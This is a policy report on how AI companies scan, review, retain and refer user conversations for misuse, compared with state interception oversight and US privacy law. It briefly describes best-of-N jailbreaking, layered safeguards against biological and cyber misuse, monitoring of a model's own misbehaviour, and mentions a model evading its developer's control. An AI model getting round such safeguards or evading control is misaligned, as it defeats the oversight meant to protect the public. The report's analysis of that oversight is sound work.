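# Oversight of AI providers that monitor user conversations for misuse

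## What is misuse monitoring, and why compare it with interception?

In misuse monitoring, a company that runs an AI chatbot, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude, uses software to search the conversations stored on its servers for users who are trying to do harm. When the software flags a conversation, employees may read it, close the account or call the police. Each company largely decides for itself what to look for and how to respond, and outsiders see very little of the result. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, found that the criteria, volumes and error rates of reports to the police were almost entirely out of public view.

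States have examined private messages for far longer than AI companies have. Interception is the acquisition of private communications by a state agency, and several countries have set up courts and commissions to restrain it, including an American court that dates from 1978. AI companies have no comparable record, so anyone who wants to know whether a safeguard works has to start from states' experience and then ask how much of it applies to a company.

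### What counts as catastrophic misuse

Catastrophic misuse is the use of an AI system to help cause mass harm, chiefly through biological, chemical, nuclear or major cyber attacks. California has put numbers on a similar idea. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. (The law reaches somewhat beyond misuse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists among its concerns a model that evades its developer's control, which needs no ill-meaning user at all.)

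In 2025, several AI companies released models with heavier safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press notice on an international scientific review. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is not enough, because people find ways around the refusals. Monitoring gives the company a chance to notice someone who has done so and cut off further help. De Mello Barreto (2025) makes this argument in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, and also separates bioterrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure from the fraud and copyright infringement that AI can assist.

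Most of what a company's rules forbid is far from catastrophic. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists harassment, illicit activity and destruction of property among the forbidden uses, and says that most enforcement involves only the company and the user. Self-harm is different because the person at risk is the user, and a crisis line is more likely to help than a police officer. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, recommend that companies keep self-harm cases away from law enforcement, partly because fear of coercive intervention leads people to hide suicidal thoughts.

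Two cases described by Cheon and colleagues show why companies find threats by individuals hard to handle. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account whose owner had used it for conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude in writing that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her on a written-threats charge. *Between 998 and 911*, from the NYU Center on Tech Policy, proposes that in such cases companies report credible, specific and imminent threats after a person has reviewed them, but have no general duty to monitor.

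The evidence also differs. The woman in Florida had stated an intention, whereas someone who asks about a pathogen has asked for knowledge that students, doctors and vaccine researchers also have good reasons to want. The company has to infer the intention from context, and its staff will read a lot of innocent writing while looking for that context.

### One harmless question, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a graduate student in microbiology has an innocent reason to ask a chatbot about a dangerous pathogen. Her seminar will discuss a published paper the next morning, and she wants help understanding a passage about the pathogen.

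Cheon and colleagues use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to trace how information moves. In this theory, information moves within a setting that has its own norms, and if the recipient, the kind of information or the conditions for sharing it change, someone has to justify the move again. This keeps changes visible even when each looks minor by itself.

The first stage is **scanning**, in which software examines the conversation before any person reads it. OpenAI says its tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. The student's words were already on the company's server, so scanning shows them to nobody new, but the company is now processing them to look for risk rather than to produce an answer. Whether that alone intrudes on her privacy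 is an old dispute in interception law. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2021, concerned British agencies that captured whole streams of cross-border communications. The government argued that the only meaningful interference came when someone selected a message for examination. The judges disagreed and held that the right to privacy applies from the moment of capture, though they thought capture followed by immediate discarding was a fairly slight interference.

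A **flag** is the mark that the software puts on a conversation it rates as suspicious. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *Risky Business* describes monitoring of an OpenAI product that picks out biology-related conversations and then checks whether the replies cross dangerous lines. The monitoring picks out the student's question because of its subject, and in this example the check then wrongly rates the reply as dangerous. She is now a false positive, a harmless user whom the software has flagged, and her account now has a record of the flag. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes a system that blocks the reply when the filters rate the activity as unsafe, so she may notice the block. If she rewords the question and tries again, as most people would, the second attempt may look like an effort to get around it.

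At **human review**, a stranger, who may be an employee or a contractor, reads what she wrote. OpenAI says its reviewers work in secure systems with limited access and have duties of confidentiality. The reviewer can see what the software missed, such as her mention of the seminar, and dismiss the case. That is the likely outcome and the right one, and she will probably never learn that anyone read her conversation.

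If the reviewer is unsure, an **account search** opens the user's other conversations and her account data. OpenAI's description includes this in human review, since its reviewers may consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. This report uses a separate term because an account search lets someone read material beyond what the software flagged. Her account holds thesis drafts that fully explain the question, but also questions about a medical symptom and an angry email to her supervisor that she never sent. The search is the step most likely to clear her, but it also exposes the most about her, and the unsent email could lead a nervous reviewer to the wrong decision.

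**Account action** covers warnings, restrictions, suspensions and bans. It exposes little that staff have not already seen, but she can lose the use of the service, and OpenAI may also close any other accounts she holds. The one benefit to her is that she finally knows something has happened and can appeal.

A **referral** is a report about a user that the company sends to the authorities without being asked. OpenAI's threshold is an imminent and credible risk to others for violence, and "egregious cases" for biology. The police may receive all or part of the conversation along with account information, and they have powers that the company lacks. Cheon and colleagues treat what follows a referral as a further step that needs its own justification, because the purpose can shift from preventing harm to punishing the user. The student should never be referred, and if she is, the company cannot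 take the report back.

### Authorisation, minimisation and audit

The basic safeguards for such a process include authorisation, minimisation and audit. Authorisation is permission from someone other than the person who wants to take a step. In the student's case, a reviewer who wanted to open her other conversations would have to persuade someone else first. Minimisation means rules that limit what the company collects, keeps, searches, reads and passes on. The reviewer might see the flagged exchange without the student's name, and the company might delete the flag once a reviewer had cleared her. Audit is a later, independent check of whether staff followed the rules and whether the system works. An auditor might sample cleared and banned accounts to see how many of the bans affected people like her.

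Each has a weakness. An authoriser relies on what the applicant chooses to disclose, a minimisation rule depends on how well staff apply it, and an auditor reviews what happened only after the harm is done.

Three state bodies have long experience with these tools. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in Washington has 11 federal district judges who rule on US government applications for intelligence surveillance. Its proceedings are closed, and the government is normally the only party. To approve electronic surveillance of a particular target, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under Section 702, a programme aimed at foreigners abroad, the court reviews the government's rules for choosing targets, minimisation and queries (searches of the collected communications), but does not approve individual targets.

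Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) says in *What we do* that it oversees more than 600 public authorities, from intelligence agencies to prisons. Its Judicial Commissioners are serving or retired senior judges. A warrant for the most intrusive powers needs approval from both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner, which IPCO's *Authorisations* calls the "double lock". In urgent cases, the commissioner reviews the warrant afterwards. IPCO also audits the agencies by inspecting them and investigating their errors.

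The Netherlands assigns approval and oversight to separate bodies. A review board called the TIB rules on each ministerial permission before the intelligence services may use a special power, and its ruling is binding. Two of its members come from the judiciary and the third is a technical expert. A separate committee, the CTIVD, checks how the services use these powers, both during and after use.

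### How far the comparison holds

AI companies scan every user's conversations for misuse, and suspicion of particular users arises from the scan. Their monitoring is therefore a poor match for the familiar picture of interception, a wiretap on a named person who is already a suspect.

Bulk interception is a much closer match. The European judges described it in stages: an agency collects and stores communications in bulk, applies search terms to them, has an analyst examine the results, and then keeps, uses or shares the product. The student's question went through nearly the same sequence. The judges found that the intrusion grows as the process advances and that safeguards are most needed when a person examines the content or analyses information about an individual. That seems to be true of misuse monitoring too. But agencies often search for a known person's email address, while a company's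 software can look for dangerous content without targeting anyone in particular. Bulk interception also mostly concerns messages that cross borders, while a company scans its own customers' messages wherever they live.

Secrecy has a similar effect in both settings. The European judges reasoned that people who do not know they are under surveillance cannot challenge it or take part in its review, so the procedure itself has to protect them. The student is in that position while the company scans, reads and searches. Companies have their own reason for secrecy. OpenAI, for example, withholds details that could help bad actors get around its safeguards. But a banned user learns of the ban and can contest it, while the target of a secret warrant cannot contest the warrant while it is in force. Users may not learn of a referral, however. None of the six American companies that Cheon and colleagues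 examined disclosed whether it would notify a user afterwards.

A chatbot company is a party to the conversations it monitors, not an eavesdropper, and this is the strongest objection to the comparison with interception. The exchange is still a communication, however. It resembles a visit to a website, and American courts have readily treated traffic between users and website servers as electronic communications for over 20 years (Stanford CIS, 2026). But because the company writes the other half of the conversation, it bears some responsibility for what its answer makes possible, and it can decline to answer. An agency listening in on two strangers cannot do that. British rules required ministers to consider whether less intrusive means could reasonably have obtained the same information; for a company, refusing to answer will often be the less intrusive way to prevent the harm. The company's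 part in the conversation also helps the case for monitoring. In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read users' chats with its AI, and Christakis observes that a company that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm.

Unlike people whose communications are intercepted, users agree to monitoring when they accept a company's terms of service. Companies rely on this consent, although de Mello Barreto notes that its legal sufficiency is often in question. The consent is also poorly informed. No company in the study by Cheon and colleagues had published the specific facts that lead to a referral, so the student could not have looked them up before agreeing. She can take her questions to another company, but an attacker who has been banned can also switch.

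A company cannot arrest anyone, which is a reason for lighter safeguards on scanning than a state would need, as long as the matter stays inside the company. That difference carries very little weight once the company refers a user to the police, as the arrest in Florida shows. In one respect the company also has more freedom than an agency under the double lock, because it writes the criteria, runs the software, reads the results and decides whom to report without needing any outside body's approval.

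The practice of matching safeguards to each step of interception should carry over to misuse monitoring. The European judges accepted advance approval of search terms by category instead of one by one, but wanted a separate internal sign-off, with written reasons, for any term tied to an identifiable person. For a company, the natural equivalent is approval of the kinds of danger it scans for, and an individual sign-off before it searches an account. The lessons about the problems of one-sided hearings should also carry over, since an authoriser inside or outside a company would also learn the facts from the person who wants permission.

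Scanning probably should not require prior suspicion of a named individual. The same judges thought that requirement less relevant to bulk interception, whose purpose is mainly preventive. They also required an authoriser independent of the executive, though not necessarily a court. That requirement is harder to apply to a company, because it is unclear whether the authoriser would have to be independent of the review team, the management or the whole company.

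Speed and scale may be the biggest obstacles to having outsiders approve individual cases. The FISC normally wants a draft application seven days before it rules, and the TIB's three members judge nearly 100 requests a week. A company has to decide whether to block a reply while the user waits, and hundreds of millions of people use these services. Outsiders could conceivably approve referrals, and perhaps account searches, if there are few enough of them, but the companies have published too little about the volumes for anyone outside to know whether there are.

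## What do AI providers scan, read and keep?

Most of what outsiders know about misuse monitoring comes from the companies that do it, through their privacy policies, help pages, transparency reports and system cards (reports on a new model's tests and safeguards). These documents are much more precise about how long a company keeps a conversation than about what causes its software to flag one. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic tightened its rules for some business customers in June 2026 and had begun to loosen them by the autumn.

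### What the software examines

OpenAI runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time. It also follows up on reports from users and other outsiders, according to its content moderation page, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026).

Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that the company has either fine-tuned or instructed to look for one kind of violation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Several can run at once during a conversation. Separate hash-matching software checks uploaded images for known child abuse material.

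Classifiers that follow written instructions matter for oversight because a company could make one search for a new subject by rewriting a paragraph. That might take only an afternoon, so if each category of search needed approval, as the European judges wanted for bulk interception, the approval process would have to keep up with changes that fast.

OpenAI also combines safety signals from across conversations, using a safeguard named in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) as "safety context". It has trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If the microbiology student were flagged by mistake, she might get a worse answer to her next biology question, and she would have no ban to appeal.

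Some scanning looks for signs that the model, rather than the user, is misbehaving. OpenAI monitors Astra for this whenever it uses tools for outside customers. The software has to go through users' work to do so, even when the users have done nothing wrong.

### Who reads flagged conversations

OpenAI has made two slightly different statements about whether a person reviews every flag. In April 2026, it wrote that trained personnel assess an account or conversation once it is flagged. In July, it wrote on its moderation page only that its team "may review flagged content". The July wording does not rule out software restricting an account by itself, in which case the student's mention of her seminar would help her only if she appealed.

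Staff read conversations for other reasons too. OpenAI says authorised employees and outside service providers may open a consumer's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and to improve models. Users can opt out of the last. OpenAI also requires privacy training and logs every access.

Anthropic employees cannot open consumer conversations by default. Anthropic says designated members of its Trust & Safety team may do so when they need to enforce the usage policy, and users can also agree to share a conversation when they send feedback. In *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic also reserves the right to use flagged conversations to improve its internal safety models.

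Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* examined the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese service DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini's interface warned users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Users typically could not tell who might have access to their conversations, or under what safeguards. The study relied on public documents, so it cannot show whether the companies follow their own rules.

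Christakis also cites research by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, which found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all train their models on consumer chats by default. This means more people could read the chats, since some companies use human annotators to prepare and check training material.

An access log restrains reviewers only if somebody checks it. Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs of access to their data. Christakis recommends that ordinary users be told when a conversation goes to a reviewer, or at least be given a record of the kinds of access that have taken place.

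### How long conversations last

An ordinary ChatGPT conversation stays in the account until the user deletes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep the conversation longer for security or legal reasons, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't specify how much longer. Flagged conversations presumably fall under this exception. Temporary chats don't enter the user's history unless the user saves them, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

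Anthropic removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days. But according to its *How long do you store my data?*, if Anthropic's software flags a conversation as a violation, the company may keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven years.

Those limits depend on the automated flag, and Anthropic does not say whether they are shortened when a reviewer clears the user. If not, the student's suspicious score could stay on file for five years after the company had deleted the text that explained it. Keeping some record is reasonable, because a company that deleted everything after a month could not connect an attempt in January with another in June, and a score reveals far less than a conversation. But the case is much weaker for people whom a reviewer cleared than for those a reviewer found dangerous.

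Human review can prolong storage. Christakis found that, among the five services, human-reviewed conversations could be kept for up to three years after the user deleted them.

### What business customers can switch off

Businesses often use these models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier results. With OpenAI's approval, customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their content out of the logs, or Zero Data Retention, which also turns off most other storage. In return, they take responsibility for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules.

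Even under the exemption, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for human review. It can also withdraw the exemption from a particular customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to in order to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. OpenAI promises to tell the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest customers but also warns any who are misusing the models.

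Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and lets customers apply for monitoring that involves no human review. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

When Anthropic released its Mythos-class models in June 2026, it required organisations that had used Claude with no data retention to accept 30 days of storage if they wanted the new models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the storage with the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A classifier that checks one request at a time may miss the pattern. Only a small set of approved reviewers can read the stored data, for example after a flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

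Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Its software looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but does not see the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

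Anthropic later announced its own alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and alerts go to their own staff, so Anthropic employees don't need to read anything. While Anthropic phases this in, eligible customers can use the generally available models without data retention, though the real-time classifiers still apply.

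Sending alerts to the customer works well when the culprit is a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password. But if the organisation itself is planning the attack, the alert goes to the suspect. Banks and hospitals are unlikely to plan one, so carefully checking which customers are eligible would remove much of that danger.

Individual users have gained nothing comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that the new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and that zero retention never did. Anthropic designed its version with more than 100 business customers and held discussions with every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. A student asking medical questions has no such bargaining power, although her questions are at least as private as a bank's paperwork.

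### The layers used against biological and cyber attacks

For the gravest risks, companies combine several safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by another. They first train the model to refuse. Classifiers then scan the conversation as it happens and can block an answer. Companies later analyze stored traffic to find campaigns spread over many requests or accounts. They ban the people these methods catch, and OpenAI also tries to detect any new accounts those people open. OpenAI had already activated its safeguards for biological and chemical risk, as a precaution, for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent.

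Astra, released in September 2026, is OpenAI's first model to reach what the company calls "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Before the release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Such a mistake could slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity.

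That warning did not include a number, and the system card's safety tests do not measure how often the classifiers interrupt a harmless user. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers. It built other tests from deliberately difficult conversations and cautions that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The results do support OpenAI's statement that Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

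Heavy blocking hinders professionals who have good reasons to do work that looks dangerous, and companies have responded with **vetted access**. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable and Mythos. Fable is open to everyone and has additional safeguards, particularly for cyber and biological risks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos as available only to approved partners. The standard 30-day storage still applies to these partners. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers first, then expand defensive use through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

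Vetting users reduces the guesswork in monitoring. A hospital's security team that asks how to exploit a security flaw is probably testing its defenses, while someone using an anonymous account opened yesterday may be planning an attack. Vetted users give up some anonymity and should get fewer refusals in exchange. But approved accounts are also worth stealing, and Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Vetting also doesn't help everyone with a legitimate purpose, such as a graduate student preparing for a seminar the next morning, who is unlikely to be approved in time.

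### What the published figures count

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists the government requests for user data it received from January to June 2026: 620 for non-content data, such as names and payment details, 146 for content, and 28 emergency requests. In the previous six months OpenAI had received 224, 75 and 10, so requests for content nearly doubled and the other two kinds nearly tripled. In that earlier period it disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the 10 emergency requests.

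Anthropic reports far fewer requests than OpenAI. In the second half of 2025 it received two requests for content, 20 for non-content data and no emergency requests. Both companies report American national security demands separately and only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for that period was 0 to 249.

Governments initiate all of these requests, whereas the company initiates a referral. Police who receive a referral may then return with a warrant for the rest of the account, but the published totals do not count such cases separately.

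In the first half of 2026, OpenAI also made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs in the United States. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the figure is almost no help in judging how a company uses its discretion when a user seems to be planning an attack.

The public doesn't know how often OpenAI uses that discretion. A spokesperson declined to disclose how many users the company had reported to the police, according to *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, Washington Post, 2026). OpenAI's transparency page has no count of referrals, human reviews or wrongful flags, and neither does Anthropic's transparency report for the second half of 2025.

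Anthropic publishes counts of bans and appeals, which come closest to a measure of error. For the first half of 2025, it reported 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and about 1,000 reversed bans (Anthropic, 2025). For the second half, it reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversed bans (Anthropic, 2026). About 3% of appeals succeeded in each period.

Most banned users never appealed, so it doesn't follow that 97% of the bans were right. Some of those users were no doubt running throwaway accounts, but others may have been innocent and given up. The company also judges the appeals itself, and nobody independent has checked a sample of the bans.

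Bans then rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). That is about 63,000 a day, so software must be making most of the decisions. The total combines bans for dangerous requests, breaches of the terms of service, and use from unsupported countries, with no separate count for each. The increase could reflect a surge in attacks or the removal of many fake accounts.

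Reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act may add some detail because, as OpenAI notes, companies have to describe their use of automated tools and human moderators. But Anthropic's report covers only the Claude.ai features that fall within the Act, and the company says the official template does not always suit a service like Claude. Figures collected on that basis could not establish an error rate for scanning private conversations in general.

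Companies also publish threat reports, which describe cases of misuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covers a February 2026 report in which OpenAI detailed the requests of a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister and with editing status reports on other covert operations. Such reports are good evidence that monitoring catches real wrongdoing and that investigators examine an account's activity closely. However, the companies choose which cases to publish, so the reports are unlikely to include false alarms.

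The table sets out the main disclosures and gaps at each company.

| Provider | What is public | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Detection methods; grounds for staff access; 30-day deletion periods; business exemptions; government requests and child-safety reports | Number of referrals; how long it keeps chats under the security exception; whether a person reads every flagged conversation |
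| Anthropic | Use of Claude models as classifiers; limits of two years for flagged chats and seven for scores; bans, appeals and government requests | Number of referrals and human reviews; reasons for the bans; whether clearing a user shortens storage |
| Google | Training on consumer chats by default; a warning in Gemini about human reviewers | Who can read a given chat, and under what safeguards |
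| xAI | Training on consumer chats by default; a reserved right to human review | Who can read a given chat, and under what safeguards |
| Microsoft | Training on consumer chats by default; an option for Azure customers to avoid human review | How much accuracy monitoring loses without human review |
| Meta | Training on consumer chats by default; a WhatsApp mode in which Meta cannot read chats with its AI | Number of referrals, and how many were mistaken |

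## What does the law allow a provider to do?

An American company needs little legal permission to scan and read the conversations on its own servers. The main federal statute on stored messages, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a communications service without authorisation, but exempts whatever the provider authorises. The Act is much stricter about disclosing messages to others. In the microbiology student's case, scanning, human review and the account search are mostly up to the company, and the legal limits begin with the referral.

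### What an American company may disclose

Companies that offer the public a communication or remote computing service may not knowingly disclose the contents of the messages they store, according to the statute reproduced in vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 2702 Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications Or Records* (2023). The statute lists exceptions that permit disclosure but do not require it.

Consent is the broadest exception. Either the sender of a message or its intended recipient can agree to disclosure, and companies rely on their terms of service for the sender's agreement. If a court decided that a chatbot company was the intended recipient of the student's question, the company could consent to disclosure itself, without the student's agreement.

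A company may also disclose contents when this is "necessarily incident" to running the service or protecting its own rights or property (govinfo, 2010). This exception fits a user who attacks the company's servers or pays with stolen cards, but it is a poor fit for a plan to release a pathogen, which threatens many people but not the company's property in particular.

The emergency exception is the natural legal basis for most referrals. It lets a provider give a government body the communications that relate to an emergency if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The Florida woman's written threat against the sheriff's office fits easily. Someone who spends months asking about pathogens is a harder case, because the danger may be grave without being urgent. A cyber attack that would cost $1 billion and injure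 nobody doesn't fit, although California's law would count it as catastrophic. Because the exception covers only communications relating to the emergency, it would not justify handing over the student's medical questions along with the flagged exchange.

Another exception covers messages that a provider obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A company that runs software to find dangerous conversations would have difficulty arguing that it obtained them inadvertently.

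*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* points out that lawmakers built the emergency rule for email and messaging, and that companies now apply it to material that is more intimate and harder to interpret. The rule provides a little accountability. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2702*, the Attorney General must tell two congressional committees each year how many accounts the Justice Department received through emergency disclosures of content, and must summarise the reasons for disclosure when the Department closed the investigation without charges. These summaries come close to a count of false alarms, but they cover only the Justice Department and would not include a report to a county sheriff.

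### Whether the Act covers chatbots

All of this assumes that the Act applies to chatbots, which courts have not yet settled. Congress wrote it for electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Pervaiz (2026) examines how these definitions, now almost forty years old, apply to services that use AI.

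There is a good case that the Act covers chatbot conversations. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that both prompts and replies are contents of electronic communications. She cites the surveillance lawyers Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who find support in the Act's legislative history for protecting a prompt even when no second person receives it. A panel reported in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that many chatbots probably fall into both categories. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably prevents parties to civil lawsuits from subpoenaing a provider for a user's chats.

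The government seems to agree, though the evidence is weak. A federal agent who sought a warrant for one user's ChatGPT records cited the Act, but listed its provisions for both kinds of service without saying which applied. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied that passage from a template for email warrants.

The doubts come from the statute's wording. For a communication service, the ban on disclosure protects messages in "electronic storage", which the statute defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. A chat history that stays in an account for years may be neither. For a remote computing service, the ban applies only if the provider has no authority to look at the contents for purposes other than storage and processing. Companies whose terms let them train models on consumer chats by default have given themselves that authority. A user who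 accepts such terms may therefore lose the statute's protection as well as some privacy. This odd result is a good reason for Congress to rewrite the definitions.

If the Act doesn't apply, a company's own promises matter more. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks its privacy policy risks a charge of deception. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). A demand for documents is not a finding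 that anyone broke the law, but the FTC is one of the few outside bodies that can compel a company to show whether its handling of conversations matches its published policy.

### When a company's search becomes the state's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, which usually means that police need a warrant to read private messages. Courts have not fully decided whether it protects chatbot conversations, but the trend favours users. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police carry out a search when they obtain phone location data from Google. It rejected the government's argument that users gave up their privacy by sharing the data with the company. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think the reasoning extends to chat logs, but warn that the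 ruling concerned location. For the contents of messages, they rely on *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court required a warrant for stored email.

The Fourth Amendment binds only the government, so a private company that searches on its own initiative doesn't violate it, however intrusive the search. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), delivery company employees opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court allowed the agents to repeat the search without a warrant because doing so revealed nothing new. Under this **private search doctrine**, police can read without a warrant what a company's reviewer has already read.

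Police may need a warrant to search further than the company did, and appeals courts disagree about when. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* describes the split over reports of child abuse images. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's files to known images, but no employee had opened them before an investigator did. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the investigator needed a warrant. Other circuits have been more lenient about such matches. The same problem could arise when a company refers a conversation based only on a classifier, and the argument for reading it without a warrant would be weaker because a classifier's result is much less certain than a match to a known file. Human review is therefore useful to prosecutors too, although it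 reduces the user's privacy.

The doctrine does not apply if the company is acting for the state, because the Fourth Amendment covers a search by a private party acting as a government agent, as Willamette Law Online's *U.S. v. Rosenow* (2022) notes. The Ninth Circuit considered such a claim in *United States v. Rosenow* in 2022. Yahoo and Facebook had investigated Carsten Rosenow's accounts and reported him, and a court convicted him of child sex crimes. Rosenow argued that federal law had turned the companies into government agents. To decide whether a searcher is a government agent, the Ninth Circuit asks whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had its own reasons.

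In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a Ninth Circuit majority upheld the conviction. American law requires companies to report child abuse material they find, but not to look for it, and the majority wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The two companies involved had their own business reasons to remove such material. One judge dissented in part. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors that Make an Electronic Service Provider*, she concluded from the companies' user agreements that one of them had acted as a government agent. If other courts followed her, a company's terms of service could determine whether evidence against its users was admissible.

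The reasoning in *Rosenow* would not cover a law that required AI companies to scan for biological weapons. Defendants could argue that each scan was a government search without a warrant, and a court that agreed might exclude the conversation and any evidence the police found because of it. Strong official encouragement might have the same effect, even without a legal requirement. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to give certain drug and alcohol tests. The Supreme Court still treated the tests as government searches, partly because the government had made it so clear that it wanted the testing.

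But the Court in *Skinner* upheld the tests as reasonable without warrants because their purpose was to keep trains safe, not to prosecute staff. A scanning law with a similar purpose might survive on the same grounds, especially if it restricted how prosecutors could use the results. Losing a prosecution would also matter less than stopping an attack. The danger to prosecutions is a reason to draft such a law carefully rather than to rule it out.

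A law that requires companies to report the misuse they find, but not to look for it, avoids most of this trouble. However, it lets a company save itself work and embarrassment by not looking. De Mello Barreto raises this problem and adds that companies could make looking impossible by moving models onto users' own devices or by using encryption that lets a model compute on data the company can't read. Privacy advocates would welcome both changes, so it would be hard to know whether a company had made them to protect its users or to avoid reporting.

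### Borrowing from bank and child-protection law

De Mello Barreto looks to two American examples for a compromise. Under a duty modelled on the child abuse reporting law, providers could report to a central clearing house, so that someone banned by one company could not simply move to the next. The second example, California's vetoed bill SB 1047, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

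The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 goes further by requiring banks to keep records of customers and transactions, and to report transactions above set thresholds. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974. According to de Mello Barreto, it did so because the government could not get the records without legal process, the rules covered specific kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear link to law enforcement. An AI equivalent would require providers to keep records of specific high-risk patterns, and police would need legal process to see them.

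How well either system works in practice is a separate matter, but the bank comparison has an obvious weakness that de Mello Barreto acknowledges. A bank statement records what someone bought, while a chat may record what they fear. The proposal therefore adds safeguards that banks do not have:

- Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon.
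- Companies could not send conversations in bulk to the government unless the software had flagged them.
- Companies would delete the collected data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it.
- Police could not use the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of another crime.
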